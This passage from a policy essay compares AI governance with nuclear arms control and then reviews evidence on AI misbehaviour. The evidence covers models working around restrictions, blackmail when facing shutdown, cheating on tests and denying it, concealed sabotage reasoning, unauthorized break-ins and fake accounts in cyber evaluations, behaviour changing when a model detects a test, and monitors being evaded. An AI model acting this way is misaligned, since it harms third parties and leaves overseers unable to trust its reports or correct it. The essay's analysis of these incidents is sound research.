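The type of document may shape what officials write, since they describe AI risk somewhat differently when they have another task. In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a workshop for about 30 security officials, researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) lists six dangers from the exercise, including misuse and war between AI powers, but also people gradually losing their place in decisions and an "existential threat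 due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence". One of the workshop's five scenarios had an uncontrollable superintelligence, and the proposed response was international cooperation to stop anyone from building it.

The organizers had asked participants to consider futures that might seem extreme, which strategy documents seldom do. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders took part and the report comes from an institute program devoted to global AI risks. Still, the report shows that loss of control can appear on a national security list beside the usual dangers when participants are asked to consider such futures. Gabbard's testimony suggests the same, since her spoken warning was stronger than her written one.

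Reports can also omit a risk for political reasons. Defense One noted that the 2026 assessment and hearing hardly mentioned AI in election interference and disinformation, which intelligence leaders had said much about two years earlier. In the meantime, the administration had dismantled much of the government's work on the subject. European officials were still warning about it that same week. The omission therefore does not show that American analysts thought the danger had passed, and the same caution applies to the omission of uncontrolled AI.

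The documents are more reliable evidence of what agencies will do, because agencies are accountable for the tasks they assign. Trump's memorandum gives officials 120 days to speed up the purchase of the most advanced models and to submit standard methods for testing them. It requires the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. It also makes research on keeping AI steerable and controllable a priority, but sets no deadline for it.

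## Arms control and nonproliferation models applied to AI

A government's AI strategy binds only that government, so restraining a rival requires negotiation. People who propose AI agreements often model them on nuclear arms control. In May 2023, for example, three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants around the world. The IAEA's methods depend on particular properties of nuclear material, and AI shares only some of those properties.

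### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five countries as nuclear powers, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They may still run reactors and even produce enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile material at the core of a bomb. In return, they must accept safeguards, the treaty's term for IAEA checks that the material stays in peaceful use.

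Each government starts by declaring what nuclear material it has and where, and the operator of each plant keeps accounts. A plant that begins the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60 should end it with 190. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

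The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent could hide a significant quantity, so inspectors cannot rely on the accounts alone.

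The accounts also cover only material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust and soil for traces of secret work. If a country breaks its commitments, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

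Safeguards rest on four assumptions:

1. Inspectors can count the dangerous item.
2. Outsiders can find out who possesses it.
3. Whoever possesses it controls what it does.
4. The main danger comes from using it, so a country can safely make and store it under supervision.

### Counting kilograms and counting operations

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is a training-compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes proposals that would require developers to report training runs above a threshold, submit to monitoring or abandon the runs. European Union law already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26.

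Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A developer would need about 29,000 such chips to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. A data center of that size uses a lot of electricity and would be hard to hide. But a run of 10^24 operations would need only about 290 chips to finish in the same time, and they could fit in an ordinary building.

The significant quantity changes little over time because it depends mainly on physics. Critics have argued that 8 kilograms is too high, since a skilled designer can make a bomb with less, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used about 6. Compute thresholds become outdated much faster because researchers keep making training more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next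 year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided new evidence of the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A ban on larger training runs would have allowed these models.

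In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these agreements would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", so the strongest Claude models may still have used more. That limits the problem only temporarily, because efficiency gains would later bring the same capabilities within reach of smaller clusters.

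Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but with each reduction inspectors would have to cover more developers and more ordinary research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it is an imperfect guide to risk. This is sensible for a regulator who can then test the model, but less useful for a treaty, because a rival government would want to verify compliance from outside.

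AI models are also harder to account for than nuclear material because they can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory. A trained model is a file, so someone can steal a copy and leave the original in place, with nothing missing. A chip, like plutonium, can be in only one place, which is why many proposals count chips rather than models. An inventory of chips shows how much computing a country could do, but inspectors would need other evidence to learn what the chips had been used for.

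Some researchers instead want to measure what models can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would each promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss abilities a model gained later.

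Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such measures because AI capability has no proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but ten more points on a test can be a small improvement or a huge one. This is a serious problem for a speed limit, which has to specify how much progress per year is too much. It is less of a problem for a fixed ceiling, because inspectors would only have to establish whether a model was above or below it, provided that models above it really were more dangerous. Even this is becoming difficult. In November 2026, the testing organization METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

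### The dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a theory of why governments can inspect some technologies and not others. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared them on two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Battleships have heavy armor and large guns that cargo ships lack, but many military drones look like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell the difference, the more closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. When use is widespread, inspectors who come to check one thing may learn about many others. For example, an inspector counting battleships in a shipyard could also study the other vessels there.

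These variables combine in four ways, with different results for arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: several ways to verify limits | Warships, aircraft: limits possible with national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits possible, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, space systems: almost no agreements |

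Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. An American official argued in 1967 that governments could often locate a nuclear plant on their own but usually had to inspect it to find out what happened inside. States accepted inspections because nuclear plants are isolated from most other military activity. West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets at risk concerned nuclear technology, not tanks or aircraft. Inspections also let Moscow see that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

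Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and wide integration the "dead zone". The superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons, which fall in this zone. By the 1980s American officials thought they could not verify a ban without inspections, but feared that inspections would expose some of their most sensitive military information. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides such cases. States may also have wanted these weapons too much to give them up. Still, records of the officials' reasoning are good evidence that the conflict between detecting violations and keeping secrets mattered.

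They place AI firmly in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries for a store or supplies for an army. An inspector who examined it closely enough to tell how it was being used might also learn about many other systems. In a 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they call proposals for an AI version of the IAEA fundamentally flawed for this reason.

This argument is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a limit on dangerous AI in general. A treaty that capped all large training runs would not need inspectors to separate military from civilian projects, since either kind might produce a system that nobody could control. But inspectors would still have to find out what the chips in a data center were doing, which could reveal company and military secrets.

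### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe's chapter instead proposes an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies. Its members would try to keep AI-enabled weapons easy to distinguish from civilian products. They might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or separate networks, and give explanations of their decisions that people could check. Members would audit one another and refuse to share military AI with countries that ignored the standards. Companies might join to win government contracts, avoid exclusion from markets and get public help with the costs.

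The history of rockets gives the idea some support. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. They later put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while civilian agencies kept launching rockets from above ground. These choices helped inspectors, although nobody made them for that purpose. Vaynman and Volpe think deliberate decisions about AI could have the same effect if the leading powers make them early.

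However, a military that wanted to cheat could leave out the watermark more easily than it could disguise a silo. Inspectors could use the watermark to identify systems that complied, but they would still have to search for those that did not. A shared standard might make cheating more costly, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, but it would not solve the detection problem that led them to propose it.

The chapter also predicts that breakthroughs will remain fairly visible, because the companies that dominate the field have commercial reasons to publicize their progress. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It also proposes to publish how much AI research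 is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors more than a watermark does, but the arrangement is voluntary, and a Chinese official might not trust evaluators invited by an American company.

The proposal is less state-centric than most arms control because companies are full members of the cartel. It still keeps the tool framing. A watermark can show that a system belongs to an army, but not whether the system will do what the army wants.

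### The controllability assumption

In most arms control treaties, governments make promises about their own conduct. They keep these promises by giving orders to their soldiers, scientists and companies. This works for warheads because a warhead does nothing until people act on it. Using the same approach for AI depends on the controllability assumption, as did the 2024 American proposal to acquire AGI.

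Suppose two governments agree never to use AI to attack each other's power grids. One of them runs an AI agent to defend its own networks. While tracing an intruder, the agent breaks into the other country's grid and shuts part of it down. No official ordered this, so inspectors who read every order and interviewed every officer would find full compliance despite the outage.

The victim would then have to decide whether the other government was lying. Attribution, working out who or what caused an attack, usually ends when investigators identify the responsible group or government, but here they would also have to establish what that government intended. If the victim had thought a deliberate attack was twice as likely as an uncontrolled one, it would initially put the chance of cheating at two-thirds. A denial would not change that estimate much, because a guilty government would deny the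 attack too. Computer records showing that officials had tried to stop the agent would be better evidence, if the victim could be sure that nobody had forged them.

Threats would also work less well against an AI system that no one controls than against a government. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack in a given year is 5 percent and the chance of an attack by an uncontrolled system is 3 percent. A treaty backed by threats might cut the first figure to 1 percent without changing the second. An official who considered only deliberate attacks would conclude that the danger had fallen by 80 percent, but the combined chance would have fallen only by about half, from about 8 percent to about 4 percent.

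A threat could still make a government more careful about the systems it runs. A precedent in international law is the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, which makes a launching country liable for harm on the ground even if it did nothing wrong. In 1978 the Soviet Union lost control of a satellite with a nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. The Soviet Union had not intended any harm, but it later paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars. Under a similar rule for AI, investigators would not have to establish intent, and governments would have a reason to limit what their agents can do. The rule would be much less useful after a lasting loss of control, because no payment could reverse it.

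Arms control has therefore dealt with failures of control before, and in several ways.

In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, in some cases with little more than an American sentry to prevent unauthorized use. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Without the code, nobody could arm the weapon, and later versions disabled it after too many wrong attempts. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and to notify the other at once of certain incidents that might lead to nuclear war.

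The 1971 agreement shows that a treaty can require governments to keep control of what they own. An equivalent AI treaty would require them to restrict agents' permissions and keep the means to shut them down. But unlike the lock on a warhead, which only has to withstand people, these restrictions might also have to withstand the agent's own attempts to get around them. Governments would therefore be promising a kind of control that engineers do not yet know how to guarantee.

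When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government told no other country. It admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring countries to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The duty depends on what was released, and nobody has to prove a motive. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which countries may report if they choose.

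Notification of nuclear accidents is a better model for uncontrolled AI than most weapons treaties, because a government could report an escaped agent without admitting to an attack. But Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Soviet help, whereas an AI agent that copied itself onto foreign computers might leave no signal that outsiders could recognize, and the company that lost it might not know either. Governments would also have to agree on a reporting threshold equivalent to a radiation level. Officials would soon ignore the reports if they covered every misbehaving agent, but waiting for a catastrophe would make the warning too late.

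*Laboratory biosafety.* Dangerous microbes, like escaped AI agents, can multiply after they get out. Laboratories therefore match their precautions to the organism. They handle harmless bacteria on an open bench but keep the Ebola virus in sealed rooms where staff wear suits with their own air supply. Even so, the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and infected several people, one of whom died. A ban on biological weapons would not have prevented this, because nobody had used the virus as a weapon.

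AI companies could similarly choose their precautions before they train or test a model. But microbiologists usually know what an organism does to people, while AI developers may learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Developers would therefore have to prepare for the worst that a new model might plausibly do, which would be expensive in the many cases where the model turned out to be harmless. Most biosafety rules are also national, and international enforcement is weak.

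These precedents show that arms control can deal with more than deliberate acts. They also suggest why control of warheads has been easier to promise than control of AI would be. The governments that signed the 1971 agreement already had working locks. If two governments signed a similar agreement on AI today, much of what they promised would depend on unfinished research.

### Limits on use and limits on building

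Vaynman and Volpe suggest in the 2023 article that governments facing a technology in the dead zone should regulate behavior rather than capabilities. A rule against certain cyberattacks, for example, would not require anyone to inspect software. They acknowledge that under such rules states can respond only after the damage is done.

This may be acceptable for misuse, but it is much worse for loss of control, because some of the damage might be permanent. A rule on use also works only if there is a user who can obey it. If a system could become dangerous during training or testing, before anyone decided to deploy it, the rule would have to apply to building the system.

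Since the start of the nuclear age, governments have considered strict limits on what may be built. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mining. His plan drew on an earlier State Department report that questioned whether inspectors could catch every country that diverted material from a peaceful plant. If countries were barred from running such plants, any plant a country ran would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to determine its purpose.

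Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and would not give up its veto. The commission approved a version of the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Each side thought the order of steps the other proposed would leave it exposed. Two countries at different stages of AI development would face the same problem.

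Unlike state-centric arms control, the Baruch Plan would have taken away states' right to possess the technology. Some people have proposed a similar international body to build the most advanced AI. This would remove much of the pressure to race, but it would still rely on the assumption that AI can be controlled. An authority that held the world's plutonium would mainly have to guard it, whereas one that built a very capable AI might lose control of it, just as a company might, though it could take more time over testing.

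Other proposals would bar everyone from building certain systems. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of those above 10^22, and place all but small clusters of advanced chips under supervision. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits. The research restriction would close the gap that Kaplan's figures exposed, but inspectors would have to monitor what scientists study, which is easier to conceal than a data center. Governments would also give up many useful products, whereas the Nonproliferation Treaty let its members keep nuclear power.

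Proposals from the industry are less drastic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles for legislation proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They include outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Pachocki's common limits go furthest in dropping the controllability assumption, because companies could no longer treat possession of a model as evidence of control and would have to show that they could monitor its behavior before they built a stronger one.

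However, each company would make these judgments about itself, and none could be sure that its competitors were equally strict. In the race model described earlier, that doubt can make it rational for every company to rush. Pachocki's limits would need an outside inspector to become a reliable agreement between rivals, and that inspector would face the same problems of measurement and secrecy as any other inspector.

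### What governments are negotiating

The most concrete agreement so far is on communication. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which were nearly identical in substance but used different terms. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text used "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

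An incident channel suits uncontrolled AI fairly well, because a government can use it to warn the other side without settling who was to blame. In the power-grid example, a quick call might prevent retaliation while the other country shut the agent out. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The Chernobyl convention specifies both. A channel also does little for a government that doesn't know an incident has happened, and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

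Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the agreement, which he gave to CNBC after the trip. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

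As Bessent describes it, the agreement would limit how AI is used by stopping commanders from handing major decisions to machines. It extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries that covered only nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk that automated forces start a war. But an officer who approved a long list of targets without checking them could still claim to have been involved, and the agreement does not cover a system that acts without anyone's permission.

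China's broader account of the Shenzhen talks said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi had made a similar point in Washington, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The Chinese wording could cover civilian systems and loss of control as well as weapons. Before anyone could check compliance, governments would have to turn it into requirements, such as tests a developer must run or permissions an agent may never have.

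A larger group of countries is working only on weapons. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

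The experts could remove the assumption of controllability from the text by requiring armed forces to show that a weapon behaves predictably and that its operators can stop it. This would go further than requiring a person to approve each attack, but it would still apply only to weapons that armed forces choose to deploy. Even a strict and binding text on autonomous weapons would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July, because they were not weapons and no government had deployed them.

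## Do today's AI systems behave as instruments?

Defenders of the tool framing expect, roughly, that AI systems will do what people tell them to and occasionally break down. If an AI system is an instrument, its failures should come from its user's orders or from malfunction, so clearer orders or a repair should end them. A treaty that covered only what governments order would then be nearly enough. Critics also expect some systems to pursue outcomes their users did not want, and to find another way when something blocks them.

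An AI agent can depart from its user's wishes for different reasons, which makes the evidence easy to misread. Suppose a company asks an agent to collect prices from a website that charges a fee. An agent that gets the prices without paying has done something the company didn't want, but only to finish the company's task. An agent that used the same access to save a copy of itself would be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Chin and colleagues draw a related distinction between an entity, which sets goals, and a system, which an entity uses to achieve them. By this distinction, the agent that avoids the fee is still a system, while the one that copies itself has begun to act as an entity.

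Dodging the fee, like rewriting the failing test in the earlier example, is already a problem for the tool framing, but it is weak evidence that AI systems have aims opposed to people's.

### Unintended actions on real systems

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States.

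In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in a tip form for the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

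The false tip fits the instrument view fairly well. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. A vague task and a gap in the rules explain most of what happened, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to mislead the police.

Anthropic calls most of the other cases "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A gap in the instructions explains these cases less well, because the restriction itself was a sign of what someone wanted. Plain malfunction also explains them poorly, since a broken tool usually fails at its task, but these models found ways to continue.

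Anthropic judged that the cases had done minimal harm. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so readers cannot calculate how common the behavior is. The review was still under way, and Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

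More serious incidents had come to light in July. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

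The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each, its written reasoning eventually recognized that the company was real, and it continued anyway. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
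- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it realized that the target was real.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of these models was pursuing a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the false briefing had led the models to believe, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were simulated. But it criticized Mythos 5 for going to such lengths to publish its software that a human participant would probably have realized this was no longer just a test. A later scan covered 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases the scan identified came from tests built by the same outside partner. By September Anthropic was calling the models' actions misaligned, but it stressed that the models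 had kept to the assigned exercise and had not hidden what they did.

The false briefing does not explain everything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July while testing Mythos 5, and in this case AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. The model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

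Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. If the model can recognize the harm when asked, a mistaken belief only partly explains the attacks. The problem was especially common in Mythos 5, but the researchers saw similar results in other companies' models.

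All of these break-ins happened in exercises where a model was told to attack something, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. That is reasonable for hacking, but the October cases suggest that models also work around restrictions during more mundane tasks.

### Ordinary use

Anthropic keeps a log of misbehavior by the agents its staff use in everyday work. One agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's access credentials to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic describes these agents as "overeager" because they took initiative in ways their users did not intend.

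Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents from agents that make honest mistakes, agents hijacked by malicious text, and agents that pursue their own goals. According to a summary of its account by gu-log (2026), Anthropic had not observed an agent pursuing its own goals in practice as of March. When it later monitored Mythos 5.1, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and those actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal. It found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight.

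A rate below 0.01 percent is low for a tool that one person uses, but can produce many incidents in a widely used service. If a company's agents produced 100 million outputs a day, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 10,000 unwanted actions each day. Most would presumably be as harmless as the spam-filtered tip, but some might delete a hospital's records.

### Tests for aims of their own

The clearest apparent examples of AI systems acting for themselves come from laboratories. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it learned from internal emails that the company planned to shut it down. In one run the model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and other misconduct occurred in up to 96 percent of tested scenarios, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Models from other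 developers behaved similarly.

Skeptics object that the model may simply be continuing a familiar story, because such a setup resembles the many stories in human writing, which it learned from, where a threatened machine fights back. Anthropic's explanation is similar. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, and it says newer models no longer behave this way.

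This explanation makes it less likely that the model had any lasting drive to survive. But no user wanted the blackmail, and an agent with access to real emails could still do harm by sending a threat copied from fiction. The episode also shows that training can produce a tendency its developers never chose, and that further training can apparently remove it. Critics of the tool framing predicted the unwanted tendency, while its defenders can point out that the developers found and fixed it.

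Later laboratory work looked for less obvious misbehavior. Anthropic describes cases where a model acted on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. Some agents altered records or hid changes to code. If similar behavior appeared in ordinary use, it would be much stronger evidence of an independent danger than dodging a fee, because it would not help with the user's task.

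AISI has tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models, although two of them often refused to help with the research. A model that openly refuses is disobeying the user, but the user knows about it.

In a later experiment, AISI gave models a work history that already included sabotage and watched whether they continued it. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible actions in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier models. For instance, it might reason about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. AISI did not know why. Because the researchers had supplied the beginning of the sabotage, the result is better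 evidence about concealment than about how often a model would start sabotage on its own.

Cheating is more common, and researchers can produce it without inventing an elaborate story. In July, AISI carried out 475 runs of its cybersecurity tasks with each of five leading models, and all five cheated. scenarica gives rates for four of them, from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87 percent of the runs in which it cheated. A cheating model is still trying to score well on the task it received, so cheating is a workaround rather than an aim of its own. But faulty instruments do not normally give users false answers about what they did.

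### Are newer models better behaved?

Some figures do not fit the worry that AI systems behave worse as they become more capable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes results from an unfinished benchmark that gives models opportunities to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released, cheated in about 10 percent of runs on average. Claude Opus 5.5, the model with the next lowest rate, cheated about three times as often.

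The improvement may be narrower than these rates suggest. Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first mistook the reported cheating for a grading error. Overall, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The trend also doesn't hold everywhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Every action in that test was simulated, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were turned off.

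A falling rate can also mean that a model has become better at recognizing tests. When AISI examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal activity, and these connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction.

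In a small experiment meant to measure the effect, peralice placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment measured agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but it provides evidence for both readings. The newer model cheated less than the older one even without the added sentence, so awareness of being tested does not account for the whole improvement. But the newer model also changed its behavior much more when told about the test.

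If this effect were widespread, tests could greatly understate how often models misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 7 percent of cases when it believes it is being tested and in 34 percent otherwise. If it believes this in 96 percent of test runs, testers will measure a rate of about 8 percent (0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34), but the rate in ordinary use could be as high as 34 percent. Nobody has shown that real models generally behave this way, and a model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily believe it is in one.

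XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their investigations of the July incident, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew someone was evaluating them.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio, warned in February that models were telling tests apart from real use more often, which could lead testers to miss dangerous capabilities. It also judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving at relevant ones such as working without supervision. The incidents that summer show that agents could by then break into real companies' systems, but none amounted to a lasting escape.

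### What monitoring can miss

If models behave differently in tests, companies have to rely more on monitoring the models in use. Many companies have one AI model check another's actions and the reasoning that the second model writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

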